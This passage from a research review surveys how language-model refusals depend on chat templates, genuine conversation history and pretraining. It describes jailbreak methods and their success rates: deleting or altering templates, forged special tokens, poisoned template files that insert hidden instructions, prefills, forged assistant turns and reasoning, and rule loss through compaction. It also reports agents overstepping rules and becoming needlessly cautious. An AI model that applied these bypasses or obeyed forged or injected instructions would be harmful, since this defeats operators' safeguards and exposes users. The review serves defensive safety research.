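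The Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a harmless mathematics problem and a request for help with mass poisoning, then stopped just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. The model named the side that led to the mathematics problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

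Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuning partly creates refusal, which selecting an existing character would not explain. Studies comparing the internal features of base and fine-tuned models have found that a small share exist only after fine-tuning, less than 1% in one study. Many of these relate to refusals or chat template tokens. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

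### Introducing values during pretraining

If late training changes a model only superficially, values that the model learns earlier should be harder to dislodge. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch. Another language model, guided by a constitution of 35 principles, wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had marked as harmful, and half came from harmless ones. A special assistant token came before each comment, so the same character appeared in many contexts.

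They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. At each size, some versions were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, some at both times and some not at all. All versions then received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, 10% of them about safety.

At the larger size, the version with comments throughout chose the action that fitted the constitution in 66.7% of test questions, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary version and 25% for guessing. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, the version with comments throughout chose a risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the ordinary version. Adding comments only in the final stage brought no such improvement. At the smaller size, the gain on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points, so the effect may depend heavily on model size,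 and nobody knows yet whether it continues in much larger models.

All the versions with comments resisted jailbreaks better than those without, but adding the comments only at the end worked at least as well as including them from the start. The improvement also depended on fine-tuning with replies that matched the character in the comments. For the version with comments both at the start and at the end, attacks succeeded 12% of the time after fine-tuning on matching replies, compared with 39% after fine-tuning on ordinary replies to the same prompts.

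Some of what the models learned in pretraining carried over to the assistant without further examples. Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular principle. The version with comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing principle at an average of 21% of the normal rate, while the ordinary version never cited it.

The appendix describes two tests of how robust the behaviour was. In one, the researchers replaced the chat template with plain text containing five neutral questions and answers, followed by the test request. In the other, they edited the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusal. Both changes removed most of the jailbreak resistance in every version, and the versions with comments lost the most. General ability changed by no more than three points. Removing the template barely changed the scores for values.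 The weight edit lowered them, but the versions with comments throughout pretraining still scored higher than the others.

This is roughly what the argument about constant cues predicts. The values expressed in the comments, which appeared in millions of varied documents, survived a change of format, but the refusals the models learned from conversations in one template did not. Putting refusals into pretraining is not an obvious solution, though, because at the smaller size, a version whose comments explained why to refuse resisted jailbreaks less well than the standard version.

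The tests have two weaknesses as evidence about the template. The plain-text replacement added five invented exchanges, so it also broke the assumption of a genuine conversation history. The researchers also measured values by comparing the probabilities of listed answers, but the jailbreak tests had the models write replies. A model could keep its preference among listed answers and still behave differently when it writes freely, so the claim that values lie deeper than refusals remains uncertain.

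### Reasoning about a written policy

Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering, without the policy in its prompt. In principle, this gives the model a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on starting its answer with a stock phrase.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested deliberative alignment on small models that learned from the reasoning of other models. In their attack, a language model repeatedly revises a harmful request. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, deliberative alignment reduced the attack success rate from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the attack changed only the request, these results do not show whether the refusals would survive a new template or a forged history.

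The models also responded inconsistently to the same request. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced a harmful reply on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. The harmful replies tended to have a lower KL divergence from the original model, before reasoning training, and their internal representations were also closer to that model's. This suggests that the models could still behave as they had before the training, and sometimes did.

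To make use of this, the researchers kept the one of the eight replies that least resembled the original model internally. This lowered the attack success rate on three safety tests by an average of 28% to 35% in relative terms. It made little difference to models with ordinary instruction tuning. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore suggest that the inconsistency may come from how the reasoning models learned to reason, in which case it is weak evidence about safety fine-tuning in general.

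## The assumption that the chat template is intact

A safety score measured with the developer's chat template carries over to real use only if three conditions hold. The software must apply the right template, which a programmer's mistake can prevent. Users must be unable to write the template's special tokens, but a careless server setting can let them. The template file must also be unaltered, and anyone who repackages an open-weight model can change it.

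### Removing or replacing the template

*ChatBug*, first posted by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, is the main study of the first condition. It tested eight models on the 520 AdvBench requests. Four have public weights (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3), and four run on their providers' servers (GPT-3.5, Gemini, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus). Two judges scored every reply: a phrase matcher of the kind described earlier, and Llama Guard 2, a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful text.

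The researchers broke the template either by deleting all the control tokens, which left only the bare request, or by wrapping the request in another model's template. The substitutes were ChatML, a format from OpenAI, and Vicuna's template, which labels the turns with ordinary words. They were able to do this with the four open models and GPT-3.5. The table gives attack success rates in percent, measured first by phrase matching and then by Llama Guard 2. A dash means they ran no separate test.

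| Model | Its own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | 52.3 / 37.9 | – |
| Mistral | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 10.8 / 4.6 |
| Llama-2 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 5.6 / 3.3 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | – | 86.2 / 77.7 |

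Llama-3 is the most informative case. Deleting its control tokens raised the phrase-matching rate from 1.1% to 65.4%, but replacing them with either substitute left it at about 1%. If refusals had depended on Llama-3's own special tokens, replacing them should have done as much damage as deleting them. The substitutes contained no tokens with a special meaning for this model, because Llama-3's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) breaks ChatML's markers into ordinary fragments. Llama-3's refusals seem to depend on some recognisable sign that a user has finished speaking and an assistant is about to reply. For this model, safety fine-tuning relies on the assumption that the request sits inside a marked conversation, but hardly at all on the markers being Llama-3's own.

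That conclusion does not hold for every model. Vicuna reached 52.3% with ChatML, and GPT-3.5 did about as badly with Vicuna's template as with none. Mistral was safer with either foreign template than with its own. Differences in vocabulary cannot fully explain these results, since Vicuna and Llama-2 share a vocabulary but reacted very differently to ChatML.

The two judges' results also differ most when the template is missing. For Vicuna, phrase matching counted more than twice as many successes as Llama Guard 2 did. A model that receives a bare request may continue the text of the request instead of answering it, and a phrase matcher counts that as a success. But Llama Guard 2 still found harmful text in half of Llama-3's replies.

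Llama-2 looks fairly robust in the table only because the test changed one thing at a time. Deleting its template gave a rate of 17.1%, and an existing jailbreak that rewrites the request gave 9.0%. Combining the two gave 99.2% by phrase matching and 83.3% by Llama Guard 2. A developer who tested each separately would have badly underestimated the risk.

### Smaller faults

Real faults often damage only part of a template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tests this case on three small models, each before and after distillation with the chat template (distillation is the imitation training on harmless material described earlier). This table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, first for the original chat model and then for the distilled one.

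| Part removed | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 12.2 → 39.8 | 11.6 → 19.6 | 17.7 → 30.8 |
| Sequence and turn markers | 16.4 → 25.8 | 15.7 → 23.4 | 32.4 → 38.4 |
| Role labels | 22.3 → 24.8 | 17.8 → 26.0 | 48.8 → 45.8 |
| Everything | 35.7 → 39.8 | 14.5 → 17.0 | 32.1 → 32.8 |

Every removal made the original models less safe, but no single part of the template explains the results. Llama was least safe with the bare request. Qwen was least safe when only the role labels were missing, so a partly broken template can be more dangerous than none. Gemma's rate never rose by more than about six points. After distillation, Llama was less safe with its full template than with either of the partly broken ones, so an intact template does not protect a model if later training has weakened the refusals that go with it.

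A single stray character in the chat template can be enough to make a model answer harmful requests. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, describe how Vicuna began doing so after an error in an unrelated experiment left a blank space at the end of its template. When they added the space deliberately and tested 100 AdvBench requests, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM-6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. Llama-2 stayed at zero and Llama-3 reached 3%. These figures come from phrase matching, but the researchers checked 80 replies by hand and agreed with 74 of the labels.

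Lin and colleagues explain that a tokenizer usually joins a space to the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token. In 10,000 web documents, it most often came before a number. With the extra space added, most of the models tended to begin with a number, as if starting a list, instead of a refusal. Llama-2 normally starts every reply with a space, which suggests that its fine-tuning had covered this situation. To test their explanation, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary examples, adding a leading space to the examples for one copy. The attack worked 23% of the time on that copy and 99% of the time on the other, although attacks using other punctuation marks still worked.

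They point out that an engineer could easily add such a space and never notice. Mistakes were more likely at the time because only five of the eight model families had a template configuration on Hugging Face. All these models are now old, and the two that resisted were among the more carefully trained, but checking a template character by character still takes little effort.

### Why the last tokens before the reply matter

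A chat model computes an internal state for each token in a prompt from that token and the ones before it. The template's opening tokens come before the request, so their states contain nothing about it. The model computes the states of the template tokens between the request and the reply from the whole request. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models rely heavily on these few tokens when they refuse. They tested six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

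They first looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. A model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. For each head, the researchers added up the attention that the last token before the reply gave to a region R, which was either the request or the closing part of the template. They then compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length:

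shift(R) = average attention to R on harmful requests − average attention to R on harmless requests

In several heads, attention shifted strongly from the request to the template. In one head of Llama-3-8B, it moved from a noun in the request to the word "assistant" in the template.

Attention alone does not prove that the model uses the information, so they also tried activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, then replaced some of its internal values with those from a harmless request. A simple probe gave a score m for how inclined the model was to comply, and it separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy. The effect of a patch is:

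effect = (m after patching − m for the harmful request) ÷ (m for the harmless request − m for the harmful request)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model treats the harmful request like a harmless one. Patching the template region in a small number of heads produced a large effect, while patching the request itself had a much smaller effect. The researchers then kept the template patch in place while the models wrote full replies to HarmBench requests. The models complied about as often as under three established jailbreaks, or more often, although the requests were unchanged. The patch requires access to the model's internals, so this result is evidence about the mechanism and not a practical attack on a hosted model.

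Some reliance on these tokens is unsurprising, because information about the request can reach the reply through them. The experiment changed what the template tokens had recorded but left the tokens in place, so it does not show what happens when somebody deletes them. It does suggest an explanation for Llama-3's behavior. If another template's tokens can collect the same information, substituting that template should preserve refusals, while a bare request would leave the model without familiar tokens in which to collect it. Neither study tested this explanation.

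The distillation experiments provide some evidence that refusal is linked to the chat template. The researchers estimated a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests. Distillation with the chat template rotated this direction far from the original, to a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.75, where 1 means unchanged. Distillation on the same material without the template left it at 0.97 or higher. The researchers hypothesize that thousands of harmless conversations in the chat format overwrite what the model had learned to associate with that format. They suggest distilling without the template and deploying with it, but say that nobody has tested this unusual arrangement much beyond their own setting.

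The template affects how models describe themselves as well as what they refuse. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight open chat models on questions about themselves, with and without their templates. With the template, they disclaimed feelings or abilities in 53% of replies and claimed something like feelings in 1%. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. Their base models made such disclaimers in only 12% of replies, so fine-tuning still affected self-descriptions without the template, but less strongly. In three of the models, Maczan found an internal direction associated with disclaimers. Adding it to a model without its template raised disclaimers to at least the level seen with the template.

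This fits Marks and colleagues' proposal that the template helps select the Assistant character. But the experiment did not test harmful requests, and the largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

### Two attempts at a repair

Jiang and colleagues tried to remove the dependence by training Vicuna on broken templates. They trained it to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests that had no template or the wrong one, or that came with the start of a compliant answer. They used 60% of the examples for training and the rest for testing. After 20 passes through the data, deleting the template or replacing it with ChatML no longer produced any harmful replies. The success rate of attacks that supplied the start of an answer fell from over 90% to between 2% and 6%.

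The extra training also lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of ten, from 6.28 to 6.02. The researchers compare this drop to going from matching a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to doing worse than the 7-billion one. Stopping after five passes kept the score at 6.15, but the ChatML attack still succeeded 35.3% of the time. Mixing in harmless examples gave erratic results. MT-Bench scores ranged from 5.26 to 6.36, no mixture stopped every attack, and with one mixture ChatML succeeded 89.5% of the time, far more than before the extra training. The researchers tested the repair on the same kinds of broken template they used in training, so the results don't show whether it would work on a new kind.

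Leong and colleagues found that a probe taken from the template region also detected harmful content in the model's answers. Without changing the weights, they used the probe to monitor the model throughout each reply and push its internal state towards refusal when the probe detected harm. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the success rates of three jailbreaks from 62–94% to 0–12%. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of the strongest jailbreak fell from 56.6% to 16.2%. The jailbreaks changed the request, not the template, so the method remains untested when the template is missing.

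### When users can write special tokens

Special tokens have a written form, which developers of open-weight models publish. If the tokenizer converts a user's typed copy into the real token, which is reserved for the template, the user has created a false turn boundary. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the condition for preventing this as

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that a user can supply

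where E(t) is the set of tokens that the tokenizer produces from t, and C is the set of the template's control tokens. They tested 256 tokenizers from the most downloaded text models on a public site, and in the default settings every one of them broke the condition.

The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat special tokens in messages as ordinary text. It left 56.6% of the tokenizers exposed because it covers only the tokens the developer has registered as special. Many developers had not registered the markers around reasoning or the results of tools such as web searches. With the setting on, the failure rate was 85% for the Qwen family and zero for models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in tool markers for 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models.

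Both groups then measured the effect of a forged boundary, though on prompt injection rather than refusals. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is only supposed to process, such as a web page. Yang and colleagues found that five recent open models obeyed a hidden instruction 62% of the time when it had no false boundary and 99.9% of the time when it came after a forged user turn. The rate was still 93% when the same text was encoded as ordinary characters, so most of the effect came from text that merely looked like a boundary. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that models often treat imitation markers in a tool's output as real.

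Zhan and colleagues reached a different result for tool outputs. They kept every character the same and changed only whether the markers reached the model as reserved tokens. Encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. The reduction was only 8 points for Qwen3-8B, but it grew to 50 when they suppressed the model's written reasoning.

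The two findings are compatible, because the reserved token seems to matter most when the model has a reason to distrust the text. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat the user's message as data, Llama-3.1-8B followed a plain hidden instruction only 4% of the time. It followed one placed behind a forged turn 98% of the time, or 50% when the forged turn's markers were encoded as ordinary text. But blocking the real tokens does not always help. It raised the average success rate of forged system messages from 47% to 68% when the prompt had no such warning.

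*ChatBug* again provides the most relevant evidence on refusals. Someone who can write a real turn boundary can end their own message early and write the beginning of the assistant's reply, called a prefill, which the model then continues. A short, generic prefill raised the attack success rate against Llama-3 from 1.1% to 92.1% when measured by phrase matching, and to 84.2% when measured by Llama Guard 2. Against Claude 3 Opus, the rate rose from 0.4% to 56.0% by phrase matching, but only to 24.2% by Llama Guard 2. The Claude test needed no forged tokens, because Anthropic's interface at the time let callers write the start of a reply.

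### Altered template files

Most of the compressed files that volunteers make from open-weight models are in a format called GGUF, which bundles the template with the weights. Fogel and colleagues estimated that the format accounted for 89.5% of compressed models on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 such models in January, from more than 2,500 accounts. The template in one of these files has no signature linking it to the developer who wrote the original.

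Fogel and colleagues demonstrated an attack that adds a few lines to a chat template. The lines inserted a hidden instruction when a user's message contained a particular everyday phrase. For all other messages, the model received the same text as before. The attack didn't change the weights or require access to the victim's computer.

The study tested 18 models from seven families under four conditions, with the altered template and the trigger phrase each present or absent, using 500 questions per condition. When the hidden instruction called for subtly wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In a second test, the instruction told models to include a link of the attacker's choosing, and this worked more than 80% of the time when the link was visible or hidden in the page code. Without the phrase, accuracy barely changed and no links appeared. Tests of three models across four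 popular programs for running them gave similar results. In two further demonstrations, an altered template made one agent leak a user's payment details and another plant malicious code in a website.

These results mostly concern obedience to a hidden instruction, and they do not show how far an altered template would lower refusals of harmful requests. The mechanism is still a reason for concern, because the instruction arrives as part of the system message, ahead of anything the operator wrote there, and defences that inspect users' messages or web pages never examine it. Fogel and colleagues also found that models that followed instructions more faithfully tended to be easier to exploit through the template.

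Hugging Face's automatic scans passed the altered files because the scans look for malicious code, and a template that inserts a sentence contains none. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the researchers published. An organisation can compare a downloaded template with the developer's original. This catches the change if a trustworthy original exists, but it also flags every harmless customisation, and many companies make them.

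The same position in the prompt can serve as a safeguard. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* describes a protective template that removes role markers from users' text and encloses the text in explicit boundaries. Fogel and colleagues tested this template, together with a safety-oriented system prompt, on one model from each of seven families, using a single collection of jailbreaks. The combination produced the rise in refusals mentioned earlier, and none of the models refused any harmless test question. The defence is meant to stop hostile users, and it would do nothing against someone who replaces the template itself.

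### Hosted services

When a company hosts its own model, its servers insert the template, callers send only a list of messages, and nobody outside the company can edit the template file. The company therefore has little reason to worry about the third condition, but the other two still depend on its choices.

One choice is how much of the prompt callers can write. Jiang and colleagues could not change GPT-3.5's template through OpenAI's own interface, but Microsoft's Azure service offered the same model and let callers write the whole prompt, including the template. The rates of more than 85% for GPT-3.5 came from tests through Azure.

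The second condition depends on the tokenizer, which also runs on the server. Zhan and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, turns a marker inside a tool's output into the real special token. A host can prevent this because it controls tokenization, but the customer cannot tell from the text whether it has. Hosting also doesn't protect against the host's own mistakes, such as an extra space or a template from the wrong model version. Such mistakes are a particular risk for companies that serve open-weight models they did not train.

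The newest hosted models may depend less on their templates than GPT-3.5 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, steered away from a document about biological weapons that had no chat formatting. That test covered one kind of request on one model, and Anthropic's own researchers ran it. Outsiders usually cannot delete a hosted model's template, so only the provider can repeat the *ChatBug* comparison on a current model and publish the difference.

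## The assumption that the conversation history is genuine

A model has no memory between calls, so the caller's software must send it a transcript of the conversation each time it replies. The history is genuine if the model wrote every assistant turn in reply to the turns before it, and if every tool result is what the tool returned. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, explain that providers adopted this arrangement because it is efficient and scales well, but it means they rely on a transcript that someone else controls.

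A caller can write the opening of the model's next reply (a prefill), invent earlier assistant turns, alter the model's recorded reasoning or change a tool's results. Ordinary software also shortens transcripts, passes them between models and loses parts of them, so the assumption that the history is genuine often fails even without an attacker.

### The opening of the reply

Suppose a model starts 1% of its replies to harmful requests with a compliant opening, and 90% of those replies are harmful. If all its other replies are safe, the harm rate is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. If a caller supplies the compliant opening, every reply starts with one, and the harm rate rises to 90%. Compliant openings hardly ever occur in an ordinary safety test, so the test cannot show whether 90% or 5% of the replies that start with one are harmful.

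In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse after being given the opening of a harmful answer, using openings of many lengths. Safe models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to produce them. It answered every request in four public test collections, averaging more than 3,500 tokens per answer. The researchers then gave each tested model a request and the first d tokens of the harmful answer, let it write 50 more tokens and searched those for a refusal.

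Without a prefill, the models refused nearly 100% of AdvBench requests. With a prefill of 25 tokens, about one sentence, most refused fewer than 10%, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% with 100 tokens. Refusals were detected only by searching for stock phrases, so the rate of useful harmful answers could be somewhat lower than these figures suggest.

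Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train models on harmful openings that turn into refusals. This helped with short prefills, but the benefit shrank steadily as the prefills got longer. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. It was also easy to undo. Fifty steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data lowered the refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

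They had more success with the assistant header, the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. In one method, a program pauses the reply at intervals, copies it, inserts the header again at the end of the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply. In the other method, a simple classifier called a linear probe reads the model's internal state at the inserted header and stops the reply if it detects harm. This table gives the percentage of requests that Gemma-2-9B refused, or the defence blocked, after a 500-token prefill.

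| Version | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained to refuse partway through | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Header inserted again | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Probe on the inserted header | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Inserting the header also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 tokens. The probe stayed close to 100% on the open models even after 2,500 tokens, and for Gemma-2-9B it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Both methods can let a few harmful tokens through before they stop a reply. They need a provider who controls the server, since anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

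### Knowing without refusing

To refuse, a model must represent the text as harmful, and that representation must affect what it writes next. Prefills seem to disrupt the second step while leaving the first largely intact.

The probe alone would be weak evidence for this, because researchers trained it on 30,000 labelled conversations and it may detect a signal that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Inserting the header is better evidence because it involves no training and the model writes the refusal itself. The header also puts the model back at the start of an assistant turn, where it learned to refuse. The gap between what the probe detects and how the model behaves is clearest in a distilled DeepSeek model. Inserting the header worked less well on it than on other models, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful text.

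Some of this information comes from the prefill. The internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped considerably immediately after the request but became easier to separate as the answer grew. A model may therefore detect harm in the answer that it did not detect in the request.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked the change token by token in four small open models. It used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words that state makes more likely later, to measure one signal from words about refusing and another from words about harm. Both signals weakened during a prefill. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to its usual level for harmless requests, but the harm signal had not. Restoring the refusal signal towards its strength just before the prefill substantially reduced attack success, which is evidence that losing this signal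 helped cause the attacks to succeed.

Newer models are not always better at resisting prefills. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefills and harmful system prompts. A developer who looked only at the overall misuse score would have missed the decline.

### Why the published rates disagree

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models. Their main test used 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote five versions of each prefill for every request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. For a version to work, two judge models both had to rate the reply as strongly helpful to someone intending harm.

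The researchers reported detailed results for six large models. The best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four others. With all 23 kinds available, the rate approached 100% for every model except the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, where it was 75%. Larger models within a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

Some of that success comes from the number of tries. With 23 kinds of prefill and five versions of each, an attacker gets 115 tries per request. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. Its near-perfect score with prefills is only about 17 points higher. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused much more reliably without a prefill, so prefills account for more of its high score.

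The results differ most for short, generic openings that merely agree to help. In *ChatBug*, one of these succeeded 84% or 92% of the time on Llama-3, depending on the judge. In the 2026 survey, they averaged 19.6%, even with five tries. The survey used newer models, more extreme requests and a stricter definition of success. It also usually placed the prefill at the start of a model's reasoning, so the model could still reconsider. Because all of these changed at once, the drop doesn't measure progress in safety training.

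Success also depends on the content of the opening. Openings that named the requested topic had an average success rate of 47.1%, and those that imitated an internal system message averaged 73.7%. In 2025, experiments on six models used a program to revise the opening repeatedly, which raised success on AdvBench to as much as 99.82% for some models. Like the best of 115 tries, that figure reflects what a determined attacker can achieve and is a poor guide to how often a typical prefill succeeds.

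| Study | What was false | Tries per request | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Short generic opening | 1 | No refusal phrase, or a classifier found harm | 92.1% or 84.2% on Llama-3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | First 25 tokens of a harmful answer | 1 | A refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens | Refusals under 10% for most models |
| Struppek and colleagues | Generic opening | 5 | Two judges found strong help | 19.6% on average |
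| Struppek and colleagues | Any of 23 kinds of opening | 115 | Two judges found strong help | 75% to nearly 100% |
| Russinovich and Salem | An earlier assistant turn | 5 | A person checked the reply | 0 to 11 of 11 tasks |

### Earlier assistant turns

Russinovich and Salem, both at Microsoft, forged an earlier assistant turn rather than the opening of the reply. The forged turn made it look as though the model had already discussed a sensitive subject and was willing to go further. They tried each of 11 tasks five times and counted a task as successful if any attempt produced the restricted content.

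Nearly every model produced the restricted content on most of the 11 tasks. Llama 3.1 did so on all of them and OpenAI's o1 on six, while the earlier Llama-2 did so on none. With so few tasks, though, each one changes a model's failure rate by nine percentage points. The study also gives no results for the same tasks with a genuine history, and some tasks, such as writing an expletive-filled rant about inflation, were mild enough that a model might have complied anyway. The study shows that forged turns can work on many models but gives no reliable estimate of how much they raise the harm rate.

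*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) presented the same material either as a series of false turns or as one long user message. The single message succeeded on average 73.5% of the time by a looser measure and 29.0% by a stricter one. Much of the danger therefore comes from a jailbreak that any user could type without falsifying the history. False turns were more effective still, which the researchers attribute to training models to stay consistent with what they said earlier.

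Deleting text from the conversation history, like adding it, can mislead a model, even when all the remaining text is genuine. *GRAF* (2025) describes an attack that removes exchanges in which the model refused and edits warnings out of its other replies. The researchers had noticed that models were more likely to refuse when the history contained earlier refusals or warnings.

Some interfaces now reject edited histories, but blocking prefills alone may not be enough. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) notes that a false earlier turn can replace a prefill by making it look as if the model has already produced part of the answer.

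A genuine history can also weaken refusals. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a model played a hostile user and the tested models wrote all their own replies. Nearly all the replies were safe in the first turns, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. In longer conversations, safety kept falling even as the user's messages became more innocuous, perhaps because earlier concessions were still in the transcript. To measure the effect of forgery, a tester should therefore compare a forged conversation with a genuine one of similar length and subject, because comparing it with a single request would mix the effect of forgery with the effect of the conversation history itself.

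### Recorded reasoning and tool results

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a caller who controls the transcript may be able to prefill the start of it. On most of the reasoning models in the 2026 survey, a successful prefill led to harmful instructions in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the harmful text was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal.

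The larger gpt-oss model was fairly resistant to generic prefills in its reasoning, giving harmful help on 25% of requests even with all 115 tries. It usually identified the problem in its reasoning and then refused. The rate rose to at least 99% when the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer. Forged reasoning that copied the model's usual safety check but reached the wrong verdict succeeded on 92.2% of requests. The model's safety therefore depends heavily on whether it did its own reasoning.

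Leaving out the reasoning lowered gpt-oss's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 points, depending on the prefill. The forged safety check lowered it by only 4.8 points. Loss of ability is therefore not a dependable safeguard, and many harmful requests are for facts that need little reasoning.

False tool results have had more mixed effects. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) tested one kind of jailbreak both as a user message and as a simulated tool result. Moving it into the tool result lowered the success rate from 58% to 20% on GPT-4o and from 52% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini. These models seem to have been less likely to act on a request when it came from a tool.

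False tool content can also make an agent too cautious. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that fabricated warnings could make agents withhold legitimate actions. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Flash did this even though its performance on ordinary tasks stayed stable. An attack success rate would not reflect this failure, because the agent does nothing harmful.

### Summaries and shortened histories

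Models can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, many programs replace the earlier turns with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary normally covers the task and the next steps but may leave out a rule that someone stated hours earlier.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect on seven recent models acting as agents. Each session began with a rule, continued with harmless work and ended with a request that would break the rule. If v is the probability that the agent breaks the rule, H is the history, C(H) is its summary and r is the final request, the effect of compaction is

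Δ = v(C(H), r) − v(H, r)

No agent broke a rule when it had the full history. After compaction, the agents broke 30% of the rules overall, from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen kept the summaries very short, and longer summaries led to fewer violations.

The missing rule explains most of this. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary omitted it. With one summary that omitted the rule, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into that summary, violations fell to zero. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 looked safe with its own summaries but broke the rules in 53% of sessions with summaries written by DeepSeek.

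Compaction did much less damage to the behaviour that safety training covers. Five of Chen's nine tasks involved company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, and violations of these rose by 50 percentage points. The other four involved actions that models often refuse without being told to, and violations rose by only six points. Two of those four showed no increase, while destroying a production database rose by 14 points and reading a private security key by 10. Each task had only 21 sessions after compaction, so these two increases amount to three sessions and two sessions. A company that deploys an agent clearly depends on an intact history to enforce rules that exist only in the conversation, but the evidence that trained refusals also depend on it is weak.

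The effect of compaction also depended on where the rules appeared in the prompt. Compaction did not increase violations when Chen put the company policies in the system message, which many programs preserve. It increased them by 50 points when the same policies came from a user and by 33 points when they came from a tool.

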